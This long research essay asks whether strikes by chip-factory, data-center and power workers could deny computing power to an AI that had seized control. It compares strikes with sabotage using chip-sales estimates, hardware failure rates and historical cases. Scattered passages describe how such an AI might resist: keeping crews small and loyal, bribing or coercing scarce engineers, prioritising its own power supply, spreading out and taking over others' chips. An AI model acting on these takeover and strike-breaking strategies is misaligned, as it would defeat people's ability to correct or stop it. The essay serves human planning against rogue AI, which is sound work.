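Newer factories take longer to recover. Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics estimates that after a seven-day strike, a factory making 28-nanometer chips, a generation from the early 2010s, would need two weeks to return to full production, while one making 3-nanometer chips, among the most advanced, would need four to six weeks. *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop* (Singal, 2026) reports his estimates and some actual recovery times from other kinds of disruption. After a 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, chipmakers had about 70% of the affected machines working again within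 10 hours. The 2021 storm kept a Samsung factory in Austin offline for nearly a month, and the chipmaker Renesas took more than three months to recover from a fire in Japan the same year.

A factory makes some chips while it restarts, so if output rises steadily from zero to normal over three weeks, it loses the equivalent of 10.5 days' production. With an 18-day complete stop, the factory would lose 28.5 days of output in total, over 50% more than from the strike alone. By contrast, Nigeria's grid recovered from its 2022 strike in about a day.

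Customers would not notice the loss at once, because a wafer spends weeks or months in the factory before it becomes finished chips. In May 2026 the world also had four to six weeks' worth of DRAM in stock. If Samsung had made no DRAM for 18 days, the world would have lost about six and a half days' supply (36% × 18). The stock could have covered that, though prices would certainly have risen.

NXP kept only about 20 people at each factory during the shutdown, working around the clock to monitor chemicals and safety systems. Samsung's factories are far bigger, but size alone probably can't explain a crew of 7,087. Samsung also wanted to protect wafers that were still moving through working machines. Making an empty factory safe takes far fewer people than keeping a full one running, so an AI might preserve its fabs through a strike with a small loyal crew if it accepted that the fabs would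 make no chips.

### The people who look after the machines

Machines carry and process the wafers in a modern fab. Samsung plans to eventually run its factories without people, but engineers still have to adjust and repair the equipment. A chip engineer quoted in the Korean press warned that machines would gradually go out of service if too few people looked after them, and that poor maintenance alone could cut memory output by 10–20%. Arun Mampazhy, an independent analyst, told Singal that the line also stops at various quality checks if nobody is there to do them.

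Some of these engineers work for the companies that make the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and its engineers service them inside customers' fabs. ASML had about 44,000 employees at the end of 2024, most of them not service engineers. Unions negotiate for its Dutch staff, but many of the engineers most important to chip output work in Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch strike would not automatically include them.

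A refusal by service engineers would probably take effect slowly, like other repair strikes, especially since chipmakers' own staff do a good deal of routine maintenance. But these engineers are few and hard to replace, which gives them a lot of positional power. Their small number also makes them easier to bribe or coerce, a worry Cotra raised about small workforces.

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, matters more than Samsung for AI processors. It makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Those four companies accounted for 97% of AI chip sales, measured by computing power, in the last quarter of 2025, according to the data visualization site Voronoi. Huawei, which relies on Chinese factories, had the other 3%.

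The one-night figures from Samsung suggest that contract chipmaking depends more on workers than making memory chips does. This may be less true of TSMC's AI chips, since a few designs sell in very large numbers. TSMC had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024 and has long operated without a union in Taiwan. Like some of the dockworkers Fox-Hodess studied, TSMC's workers hold a strategic position but would have to organize a strike almost from nothing.

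SK hynix has about 35,000 employees and a recognized union, but its profit-sharing deal gives them good reason to keep working. Gioino reports that the deal could pay them an average of more than $460,000 each in 2026. SK hynix is also the leading maker of HBM, with 62% of the market in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung. A strike at Samsung alone would therefore have left most of the supply intact.

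Construction workers can slow the future supply of chips by delaying new factories. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that a strike by concrete truck drivers in June 2026 disrupted construction at Samsung and SK hynix sites. Fabs take years to build and equip, so such a delay would affect chip buyers long after the drivers had returned to work.

### Six months without new AI chips

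Suppose workers everywhere stopped deliveries of all new AI chips from January 1 to June 30, 2027. Figures from the research group Epoch AI make it possible to estimate the effect. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 4.5 million of these were sales in the last quarter, going by Voronoi's ranking. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, sales in the *n*th quarter after the end of 2025, in millions, are

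4.5 × 2.5^(*n*/4).

This gives 33 million for 2026 and a total of 53 million by the end of the year. That would be about 2.6 times the total a year earlier, which matches the growth in computing capacity that Epoch found in November 2026. Another 32 million in the first half of 2027 would bring the total to 85 million. With no deliveries in those six months, the total would stay at 53 million, or 62% of the trend.

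| Length of the stop | Total on trend (million H100-equivalents) | Total with no deliveries | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 56 | 53 | 95% |
| 3 months | 67 | 53 | 79% |
| 6 months | 85 | 53 | 62% |
| 12 months | 135 | 53 | 39% |

Apart from wear, a worldwide chip strike would not reduce the total computing power. The amount in use would rise at first, because chips take time to install. Epoch assumes a delay of about three months between sale and operation, so roughly 42 million H100-equivalents would be running when the strike began and 53 million three months later, at the end of March, an increase of 27% in the computing power available to an AI.

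The 62% depends mostly on how fast sales would have grown. If they had stayed at the level of late 2026, the total after six months would be 70% of the trend. Errors in Epoch AI's estimates matter less, because an error that changed the existing stock and new sales by the same proportion would cancel out. *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction.

A six-month strike at Samsung alone would do much less. The total would reach 94% of the trend if HBM limits how many AI chips the world can make, Samsung still has 17% of the HBM market and nobody else can fill the gap. Even if Samsung's share has doubled, the total would reach 87%.

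The shortfall would continue after the strike ended. If factories resumed at the pace they had planned for the second half of 2027, the total at the end of the year would be 76% of what it would have been on trend. If they resumed at the pace they had reached before the strike, it would be 63%, and the AI would stay six months behind for as long as growth continued.

Six months might greatly help people trying to regain control, especially if the AI needed more chips to design or run the robots that would replace them. But the AI might still grow in the meantime by making its software more efficient, as Cotra suggests, or by taking over chips that other people were using. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. An AI that began with all of those companies' chips could have quadrupled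 its computing power by taking over the rest.

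## How long would a data center run without its technicians?

A large data center could probably run for weeks without its technicians and lose only a few percent of its computing power, because software already deals with many everyday faults. But one cooling or power failure could stop a whole hall within hours if nobody was there to fix it. Operators have published good figures on how often machines fail in data centers with normal maintenance, but there seem to be none for a data center where repairs have stopped, so estimates beyond the first few days depend heavily on assumptions.

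### Who works in a data center

A data center needs hardware technicians, electricians and cooling engineers, as well as guards to control who gets in and stock clerks to keep spare parts coming. Industry representatives told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center may have about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. If only the operator's own staff went on strike, about half the workforce might still turn up.

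AI data centers can be much bigger. Microsoft (2026) counted nearly 550 full-time employees on site in June at Fairwater, its new data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. That number probably includes contractors, since Microsoft's earlier forecast of 500 did (Microsoft, 2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the power of the building's computing equipment at 369 MW, so there are about 1.5 workers per megawatt. Microsoft expects about 800 people there once a second building is running. If that building doubles the power, as Epoch AI projects, the ratio will fall to about 1.1.

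Other sites seem to need far fewer people. Latitude Media, which covers the energy business, puts the most automated campuses at 25 to 40 operators per 100 MW. At that rate, Fairwater would need only 92 to 148. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that large data centers often employ between a few dozen and a few hundred people once running, and that Meta expects more than 300 at its $10 billion site in El Paso, Texas.

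Oracle gives the highest figure. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026), an Oracle executive, writes that the company's sites typically have more than a thousand workers as operations grow. But Quartz (2026) reports that in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle has a campus, the main developer promised only 57 permanent jobs in return for a limit on its property taxes, and another company planned to hire just over 100.

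These figures count different things. A count of operators may leave out guards, a promise to the tax authorities is a minimum, and a company that wants local support has a reason to quote a high number. In a strike, the number of people who can repair the power and cooling equipment matters most, but companies rarely publish it.

Such people are hard to find. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, found in its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) that 53% of operators had trouble filling vacancies, up from 46% a year earlier. Electrical work was one of the two areas where operators most often lacked skills. An AI would probably find it easier to replace junior staff. They have the highest turnover, according to another Uptime survey (Weinschenk, 2025, *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis*), so operators already have to train newcomers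 constantly.

### What software can fix from a distance

Software can restart a program, reboot a server or move work to another machine without anybody entering the building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this while training AI models. A monitoring tool looks for the machine that is holding up the others. When Meta tested the tool with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Automation then takes the faulty server out of service, and a spare can replace it.

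Some faults took Meta's engineers much longer. Errors in the calculations themselves caused 37 interruptions, and the engineers needed several hours to several days to trace them to seven machines. But they could do this work at a keyboard, so an AI could presumably do it too.

It is much less clear how many faults need more than a restart. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites figures showing that restarting on the same hardware solved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but 73% in a study of a 256-chip cluster. The remaining 77% and 27%, respectively, needed a reset, a repair or a replacement. Software can do many resets, so the shares that needed a technician must have been lower.

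Replacing a cable, cleaning a filter or mending a pump is physical work, and robots can't yet do most of it. Operators also choose to keep people in charge of some tasks. In the Uptime survey, 71% of operators would trust a trained AI to analyze sensor data or rank alarms, but only 16% would let it reconfigure electrical or mechanical equipment. A misaligned AI that ran the company could quickly change that policy, though some equipment would still have no remote controls.

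### How often machines fail

Meta's Llama 3 training run, which the company described in 2024, is still the usual reference for how often training is interrupted. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats the figure of 419.

Meta has since reduced its rate of interruptions. In a later job on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the Llama 3 run had 3.8, so the rate fell by about 40%. Hardware caused 78% of the later interruptions. The chips' memory was the most common cause, at 23% of the total, while network switches and cables caused 5% and cooling 0.3%.

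The failure rate per chip may rise again in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, but scaling up the rate they measured on 32,000 chips would give one every 50 minutes. Larger clusters need more network equipment, which might explain part of the difference. *From Detection to Recovery* estimates one failure every 30 minutes.

Most individual network parts are very reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month. At that rate, fewer than 1% of these links would fail in a year, even without repairs. A failed switch does more damage, because it can cut off every server connected to it.

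### How fast the chips would disappear

Suppose that 9% of the working chips fail for good each year and nobody replaces them. The share still working after *t* years is

0.91^*t*.

Half the chips would be left after about 7.3 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.91).

The 9% is an assumption, but Meta's figures imply a similar rate if each hardware interruption destroys one chip. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them due to hardware, there would be about 8 hardware interruptions a year for every 100 chips. If each one instead permanently disabled a whole eight-chip server, almost half of the chips would be gone within a year. The real loss is presumably in between, since many faults clear after a reset and some servers can keep working with a bad part.

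IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the failures needed a repair by the manufacturer. If none of the failed hardware returned to service, a cluster would lose 22–46% of its hardware in a year.

| Time without repairs | Still working at 9% a year | Still working at 2% a month | Still working at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
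| 1 month | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 3 months | 98% | 94% | 86% |
| 6 months | 95% | 89% | 74% |
| 1 year | 91% | 78% | 54% |
| 2 years | 83% | 62% | 29% |
| Half are left after | 7.3 years | 2.9 years | 1.1 years |

Losses might slow after the first months. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of several thousand chips in which machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after a repair. The worst machines would drop out early and leave a more reliable group behind. Aging would eventually raise the failure rate of those that remained.

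### When a whole hall stops

These calculations are too optimistic because they treat each failure as separate. Thousands of chips share the same cooling, power and network equipment, so a failure there can stop them all at once.

On August 30, 2023, a storm in Sydney caused a dip in the grid's voltage that knocked the cooling units for two Microsoft data halls offline, and most of them did not come back on. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reports that Microsoft partly blamed its night team of three, which was too small to restart the cooling in time. Three was apparently the number of technicians able to do that job, not the total number of people on site. Microsoft then raised it to seven.

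Just under three hours after the voltage dip, Microsoft decided to switch off the equipment in both halls to protect it from the heat, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney* reports that some services were offline for up to 46 hours. With nobody there, the halls might have stayed off much longer, although switching off the servers also cooled the building enough for the cooling units to restart.

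Such failures are fairly common even with a full staff. In the Uptime survey, 47% of operators had had an outage that mattered in the past three years. Of the 85 who named the main cause of their latest one, 56% blamed power, though that is a small sample and most of the outages were minor.

Data centers guard against these faults with spare equipment. About 40% of operators in the survey mostly install one more power unit than they need, and 44% install twice as many as they need. The spares protect a hall only until they fail too, so prompt repairs are important.

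Suppose a hall has six cooling units and needs five, and each unit runs for 24 months on average before it breaks down. Without repairs, the first breakdown comes after an average of 4 months (24 / 6) and the second 4.8 months later (24 / 5), so the hall runs short of cooling after about 9 months on average. The chance that it runs short is 2% within one month, 15% within three months and 40% within six.

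A hall that ran short of cooling could stay open with fewer servers. When the second cooling unit failed, an AI could switch off a fifth of the servers and run the rest. If it kept doing this as more units failed, the hall would on average still have cooling for 89% of its servers after six months. The AI would not always get enough warning to do this. In Sydney, for example, five working units went offline at once.

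A few loyal technicians could prevent most of this damage. Even if each repair took them a month, the hall in the example would have enough cooling about 98% of the time, for as long as they stayed. They would not need to work on the servers. If a strike let even a small crew of cooling engineers and electricians keep working, the main remaining damage would be the slow loss of chips.

### Training would suffer first

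In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in step, and a single failed component can halt the entire job, as *MCCL* (2026) points out. The share of time spent on useful work is then roughly

1 − (time to recover / time between failures).

With a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, Salpekar and colleagues report that the chips do useful work 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups and letting the other groups keep working while one recovers, so better software can make up for a lot of unreliable hardware.

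Software can't supply new hardware. Suppose a training job keeps 2% of its servers as spares and loses 2% a month. The spares would run out in about a month, and the operator would then have to run the job on fewer machines. Faulty equipment can also slow a job without stopping it, because the other machines have to wait for the slowest one until software identifies it.

Answering queries is much less fragile than training. Each copy of a model needs only a limited group of chips, so one failure interrupts one copy while the others keep running. *ReviveMoE* describes software that gets the group running again without waiting for a repair. An AI facing a strike could stop training and use its remaining chips to run copies of itself. It would improve less but could keep operating with many broken machines.

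### Gas turbines and liquid cooling

An AI with its own gas turbines would depend less on the grid's workers but would still need people to run the turbines. One of the companies at Abilene planned to hire turbine plant operators along with its data center technicians. A few people can run a gas plant for weeks, but workers have to shut the turbines down regularly to inspect them. A site with several turbines can shut them down one at a time if it has a spare.

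According to Latitude Media, a modern gas plant needs about a third as many permanent workers as onshore wind farms with batteries of comparable capacity. But wind farm crews mostly do maintenance that can wait. Many of the power workers a data center depends on work for other companies. Meta's campus in northern Louisiana will get its electricity from 2.3 GW of new gas plants that the utility Entergy is building, so Meta's headcount will not include the people who run them.

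Newer AI chips give off so much heat that many data centers now cool them with liquid. Pumps have to keep the liquid moving, and people have to check for leaks and keep the liquid clean. If the flow stops, the chips heat up faster than they would in an ordinary air-cooled hall, so they have to slow down or switch off quickly. Donnellan and colleagues expect the risks from cooling failures to become more complex as operators pack more power into each rack. In their survey, 24% of operators had racks that drew 30 kW or more, up from 19% in 2025.

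Neither technology seems likely to need many people working constantly, but both probably make a data hall more dependent on having a few specialists within reach.

### Strikes by data center staff

No strike appears to have interrupted a modern data center. Strikes may have interrupted the government and bank computer rooms of earlier decades, but those disputes are harder to trace.

The closest recent case is a five-day strike in 2026 at DXC, a contractor that runs computer systems for Australian government agencies. Its workers had gone five years without a raise, and they refused overtime and on-call work over a weekend when one district was electing a member of parliament. The Australian Electoral Commission said the strike would not affect its work, according to Information Age. Five days is probably too short for missed repairs to matter much, and DXC had made contingency plans.

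In September 2026, about 14,000 security guards authorized a strike at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies. They worked for outside agencies and guarded offices, not data centers (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). Unions are divided over data centers, which bring their members construction work but may put others out of work (Bomey, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, 2026).

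The lack of a precedent is weak evidence that such a strike would fail, because data center workers may never have tried one on a large scale.

### Onset and depth

The first noticeable loss could come within hours if a hall had a serious fault on the first night, as in Sydney, but in most halls it would probably take weeks. The table combines the loss of chips with the cooling example and gives averages over many halls.

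| Time without repairs | Low estimate of computing power lost | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 2–4% | 7% |
| 3 months | 2% | 9–20% | 27% |
| 6 months | 5% | 21–47% | 56% |
| 1 year | 9% | 44–81% | 87% |

The low estimate assumes that 9% of chips are lost each year and that cooling never fails. The middle estimate uses IBM's rate of 2% a month. Its lower figure assumes an AI can switch off some servers when cooling runs short, and its higher figure assumes the AI has to close the hall. The high estimate uses a rate of 5% a month and also assumes the hall has to close.

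IBM and Meta measured their failure rates, and the length of the Sydney outage is on record, but the rest is inference. Nobody has measured how many faults would become permanent without repairs, and the breakdown rate of the cooling units is made up. The table also leaves out power failures, so the high estimate is not an upper limit.

An AI would also find it hard to replace the chips it lost, because installing new ones takes technicians too. On the growth trend estimated from Epoch AI's figures, the chips in operation would increase from 42 million to 53 million H100-equivalents in the first three months of 2027. If everyone who installs and repairs them walked out for those three months, the AI would have the original 42 million, less the 9–20% lost in the middle estimate, which is 63–72% of what it would have had otherwise. More than half of the shortfall would be new chips that had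 not been installed.

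## Would a strike deny power and chips faster than sabotage?

A strike would usually be slower than sabotage, which can cut off electricity within minutes. Most strikes need days or weeks to have much effect. But sabotage tends to be local, and repair crews usually restore the supply within days. A strike that nearly everyone joins can affect a whole country and last for months, partly because it also stops repairs. In data centers and chip factories, a complete strike would probably deny an AI more computing power than local damage would, though more slowly.

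### Four days in North Carolina and Berlin

Shortly after 7 p.m. on Saturday, December 3, 2022, an attack on the grid in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to more than 45,000 customers, which was most of the county but less than 1% of the state's electricity customers. About 35,000 still had no power on Tuesday, according to OPB's *North Carolina power cut by shooting could come back earlier than planned* (2022). KJRH's *Power restored in North Carolina county after power substations damaged by gunfire* (2022) reports that repair crews worked 24-hour shifts. WFDD (2022) reported that almost every household had power again by 5 p.m. on Wednesday, 94 hours after the outage began.

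An attack in southwest Berlin on January 3, 2026, was similar in size. It cut power to about 45,000 households, or 100,000 people, and more than 2,200 businesses, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) by OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. Berlin has nearly four million people, so fewer than 3% lost power. DW (2026) reported that about 17,000 households had power again by January 5 and the rest by mid-afternoon on January 7. Even so, the outage was the city's longest since 1945.

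OSW links the far-left group that claimed responsibility to earlier outages in and near Berlin in March 2024 and September 2025. The grid recovered each time, so the attacks caused no lasting shortage.

When damage is local, the rest of the country can help. Soldiers and charities assisted people in Berlin, and the city paid for hotel rooms. A data center in an affected district could probably bring in generator fuel from a few miles away, but in a national fuel strike it might have nowhere to get it.

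### What repair crews achieved in Ukraine

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid are far larger than anything saboteurs could manage, so they are a severe test of how much damage a grid can take if its workers are willing to repair it.

Before 2022, Ukraine had about 38 GW of generating capacity that could run when needed, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025). By mid-January 2026 it had roughly 11 GW, while demand was 18 GW. The IEA's *Energy System Resilience* (2026) reports that some areas were losing power for 17 hours or more a day.

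The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) said in March that Russia had damaged more than 9 GW of capacity since October, equal to half of peak winter demand. By early April, more than 14,000 energy workers had restored 4 GW, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026). Con Edison locked out more than half that many workers in New York in 2012. The repairs in Ukraine cut the loss from 50% of peak demand to about 28% (5 GW of 18 GW). The remaining loss may be slightly larger, because in March the ministry described the capacity recovered by then as only partially restored.

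Repairs also contributed more than imports. Ukraine bought 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours from its neighbors between December and February, an average of about 1.7 GW. That was less than half of what repair crews had restored by April.

The quick recovery depended on supplies and planning as well as the workers. The Atlantic Council attributes it to spare parts already in place, trained repair units and close coordination between companies, ministries and the military. More than 40 countries sent equipment. Some equipment takes up to a year to make, so even a willing crew can run out of equipment to install.

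In April, OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026) concluded that Russia had again failed to paralyze Ukraine's power system but had weakened it significantly. Repairing the remaining 5 GW at the winter's pace would have taken another seven or eight months, if nothing else had been hit.

Russia resumed heavy attacks in the autumn. Ukraine's energy ministry has counted more than 1,000 attacks since September, and an analyst says they are overwhelming the country's ability to repair the damage (ABC News, 2026, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*). In mid-November almost 700,000 families were without power, and repairs around Kyiv were taking four days (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*). By December 4 the grid operator had extended round-the-clock outages to most regions (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*).

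Culverwell (2026), in *Reporter's notebook*, describes a power station where people work 12-hour and sometimes 24-hour shifts with no days off, and where one attack can undo months of repairs. Culverwell spent more than an hour of his six-hour visit in a bomb shelter, and the crew lost that time too. The head of the company that runs the station still expects to recover faster than in previous winters because the company has stockpiled spare equipment. Even if each repair is faster, the company may fall behind if attacks become more frequent.

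These crews are repairing their own country's grid in wartime, and few people would work like that for an AI that had seized power. But many might still repair a grid that supplied their neighbors, whoever controlled it. Damage that leaves families without heat could therefore bring back some workers who would otherwise have refused to help the AI.

### How the two compare

| | Sabotage | Strike |
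|---|---|---|
| Onset | Minutes | Hours if power workers lower output themselves; usually weeks for fuel, repairs and chips |
| Depth | Often total, within a small area | Anything from no effect to a national blackout |
| Duration | About four days in Moore County and Berlin; months after heavy damage | As long as the strikers hold out, from under two days to almost a year in past disputes |
| Geographic reach | A district or a county | Up to a whole country |
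| Reversibility | Depends on repairs and spare parts | Grids can recover in about a day; chip factories need weeks |
| People needed | Very few | Often thousands, including nearly everyone with certain skills |
| Harm to the public | Sudden, with no chance to prepare | Sometimes just as severe, but strikers can agree to exceptions |

Because a strike is reversible, unlike an explosion, strikers can bargain by offering to go back to work. They can also restart part of the supply, as Iranian oil workers did. A strike leaves the equipment intact, though that helps whichever side wins.

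### Electricity

Strikes can be almost as fast as sabotage when power workers lower output themselves, as they did in Northern Ireland and probably in Nigeria. Most other strikes took days or weeks to affect the supply, if they affected it at all.

A strike can also cause a larger total loss of power than sabotage. In Berlin, about 45,000 households were without power for the first two days and about 28,000 for the next two, or roughly 150,000 household-days. The October 2024 blackout in Guadeloupe cut off about 230,000 homes. Most had power again within a day and the rest within 39 hours, or perhaps 250,000 household-days. Guadeloupe has a tenth of Berlin's population, but the strike there affected everyone.

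Guadeloupe's small, isolated grid is unusually favorable to strikers. Larger grids have spare capacity in case they lose big plants unexpectedly, and this can keep customers supplied when plants are damaged or when workers strike, as they did in France in 2023.

An AI that controlled the grid might escape either kind of blackout by supplying its data centers first. Ukraine met only about 60% of its demand from its own plants in January, but that is still far more power than most countries' data centers use. Such an AI could probably have kept its machines running through that winter if the lines to them still worked.

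### Data centers

For data centers, a strike would be slower than damage but could cost an AI much more computing power.

Suppose an AI ran on 50 data centers of equal size. If one stopped completely for four days, the AI would lose 2% of its computing power during the outage, or 0.09% of the computing it could have done over three months (2% × 4 / 90). If every technician at all 50 sites walked out instead, the middle estimate is that 9–20% of the computing power would be gone by the end of the three months. If that loss built up steadily, it would average about 5–10% over the period, at least 50 times the loss from the four-day outage.

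Even if the damaged site never reopened, the walkout would have caught up with it in about a month.

This comparison favors the strike because it assumes nobody makes repairs. If half the technicians stayed and could keep up with the serious faults, the AI might lose almost nothing. A strike at only one of the 50 sites would do less in its first month than a four-day outage there, unless a cooling or power failure stopped the whole site. The strike's advantage comes from many sites striking at once, which no data center workforce has ever done.

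The assumption of equal sites also matters, because an AI that relied on a few very large data centers would lose more in any single outage, whatever the cause. But it could move its most important work elsewhere, and it would have an obvious reason to spread itself out.

### Chip factories

Speed matters much less in chipmaking, because an AI keeps the chips it already has.

Damage can disrupt a single factory for longer than a strike. Renesas needed more than three months to recover from its 2021 fire, while a factory would lose about four weeks of output to an 18-day strike. But many factories supply AI chips. If a factory that makes 5% of the world's AI chips were damaged and closed for the first three months of 2027, the world would end that quarter with 99% of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had. If every factory stopped deliveries for those three months, the figure would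 be 79%.

But chip workers have never come close to a worldwide strike, and a six-month strike at Samsung alone would still leave the world with about 94%. So the strikes they could realistically organize today would do somewhat more than the loss of one medium-sized factory, but far less than a stoppage of the whole industry.

### Surprise and turnout

The main argument that sabotage would be faster is that it needs few people. It doesn't require thousands of colleagues to agree that an AI has taken control and to stay united for months. A strike is also hard to organize in secret, and the operator can use the warning to prepare, as Britain's Generating Board, Con Edison and Samsung all did.

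Sabotage also loses its surprise, but only after the first attack. Operators would then have more spare parts and more guards before a second attack. Ukraine's power companies built up their stocks of spare equipment over several winters of damage. OSW expects the Berlin attack to lead Germany to toughen a law that would require infrastructure operators to plan for sabotage.

A strike warning can also lead the operator to give up output before anyone stops work, as Samsung did. An AI that had to guard against strikes everywhere would spend money and labor on stockpiles and reserve crews instead of on growth. It is hard to say whether this would slow the AI down much.

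The more serious objection is that a partial strike may deny nothing, because a power plant might keep running with only a quarter of its qualified operators. Someone who doubts that most workers would join might conclude that a strike is useless, whereas sabotage doesn't depend on turnout.

That conclusion goes too far for power grids, because a minority of workers in the right jobs has sometimes been enough, as in Northern Ireland. Low turnout is a bigger problem for strikes at data centers, where a few technicians could do the most urgent repairs.

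The most widespread strikes in history stopped at national borders, and an AI might have data centers in a dozen countries, so strikes have less of an advantage in reach. Saboteurs would face the same problem and have much less chance of affecting even one whole country.

### Harm to the public

Blackouts hurt people first. The Berlin attack cut power to 74 care homes in January. In Moore County, authorities urged people with medical needs to go to a shelter with a generator or leave the county, according to OPB's *What we know about the attack on two North Carolina power substations* (2022).

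Continuing damage to Ukraine's energy infrastructure left hundreds of thousands of people without heating, many of them for weeks, while temperatures fell below −20°C. At times civilians had electricity for only a couple of hours a day. The UN's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) adds that outages cut the water supply in tall buildings, disrupted health care and drove some people from their homes. It concludes that the attacks appear to have violated international humanitarian law.

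A long power strike in winter could do much of the same harm as sabotage, but strikers can see that harm coming and may be able to spare hospitals if they control where the power goes.

In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three emergency measures: an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools that would fight the rogue system. He finds that none is likely to be reliable. The pulse could cause massive damage to infrastructure the public depends on, and an internet shutdown would disrupt essential services without necessarily stopping the AI. He thinks the AI tools are relatively more promising but highly speculative.

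Vermeer left out attacks on power or computing sites because at first look they seemed difficult to carry out on a global scale. That supports the view that physical damage is too local to defeat an AI spread over many countries. He also left out nontechnical measures, so he doesn't assess strikes. He assumes an AI that can function without human maintainers, which would make a strike pointless.

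One of his conditions for using the pulse is that it would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back. Strikes can be judged by the same test. A national blackout could easily fail it, whether strikers or saboteurs caused the blackout. A walkout by data center technicians would do better, because it would reduce the AI's computing power without cutting off everyone else's electricity. Hospitals and banks that relied on the same data centers would still suffer, but probably much less than in a blackout.

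A strike at chip factories would do the least immediate harm to the public, though phones and computers would become more expensive. But the strikes that would hurt people least are also the slowest to take effect, and people trying to stop an AI might not have weeks or months to wait.

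## Would enough workers join, and could an AI break the strike?

Enough workers might join if the takeover were obvious and they already had unions to call a strike. This happened in Germany in March 1920, when a general strike that shut down Berlin's utilities helped defeat a military coup in less than five days. But a takeover by a misaligned AI would probably be harder to recognize than soldiers marching into a capital. The AI could also offer workers huge bonuses to stay, and many sites could keep running if only a small part of the workforce accepted.

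### A coup that lasted less than five days

On Saturday, March 13, 1920, troops hostile to the German republic marched into Berlin and took over government offices. General Walther von Lüttwitz and Wolfgang Kapp, an official, led the coup, now known as the Kapp Putsch. President Friedrich Ebert and most of his cabinet fled. Over the weekend, Ebert's government and the trade unions called a general strike. More than 12 million people stopped work within days, according to German History in Documents and Images, a collection of historical sources. That was about a fifth of the population.

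By Monday Berlin had no electricity, gas or running water. The coup's leaders threatened pickets and strike leaders with death, but the strike kept spreading until almost no trains were running in the country. Kapp resigned on Wednesday.

Kapp had other problems besides the strike. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, his press office couldn't find typists for his first proclamation. Officials at the state bank refused to sign the forms to release money to him, and the men he told to take it by force wouldn't do it. On Tuesday night a battalion in Berlin mutinied, and by morning the city's security police wanted Kapp to resign. It is hard to say how long he would have lasted if the power workers alone had struck.

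An AI would avoid some of these problems because it could write its own proclamation and move its own money. It might also be quicker to use force than Kapp and Lüttwitz, who rejected their colleagues' suggestion to shoot union leaders. But an AI's machines would stop without power, while Kapp's soldiers could hold Berlin in the dark.

### Does an AI need consent?

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a general theory from cases like this one. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argues that rulers have no power of their own but draw it from six sources, all of which depend on other people's cooperation. If enough people withhold that cooperation, and keep withholding it when punished, the ruler loses power, because punishment works only if people fear it enough to obey again.

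An AI would need some of these sources much less than a human ruler does.

| Source of power | What a human ruler needs | What an AI would probably still need |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People who accept the ruler's right to rule | Very little, if nobody knows it is in control |
| Human resources | Large numbers of people who obey and help | People for physical work |
| Skills and knowledge | Officials and experts | Mainly hands-on skills |
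| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience, shared beliefs | Workers' habit of following instructions |
| Material resources | Money, property, transport, communications | Electricity, chips, cooling and repairs |
| Sanctions | Police and soldiers | Police and soldiers, until machines can replace them |

Sharp also writes that rulers need more help as their control becomes more detailed. An AI might not, because it could supervise millions of people by running more copies of itself. His theory therefore applies to an AI mainly when the AI needs people to do physical work.

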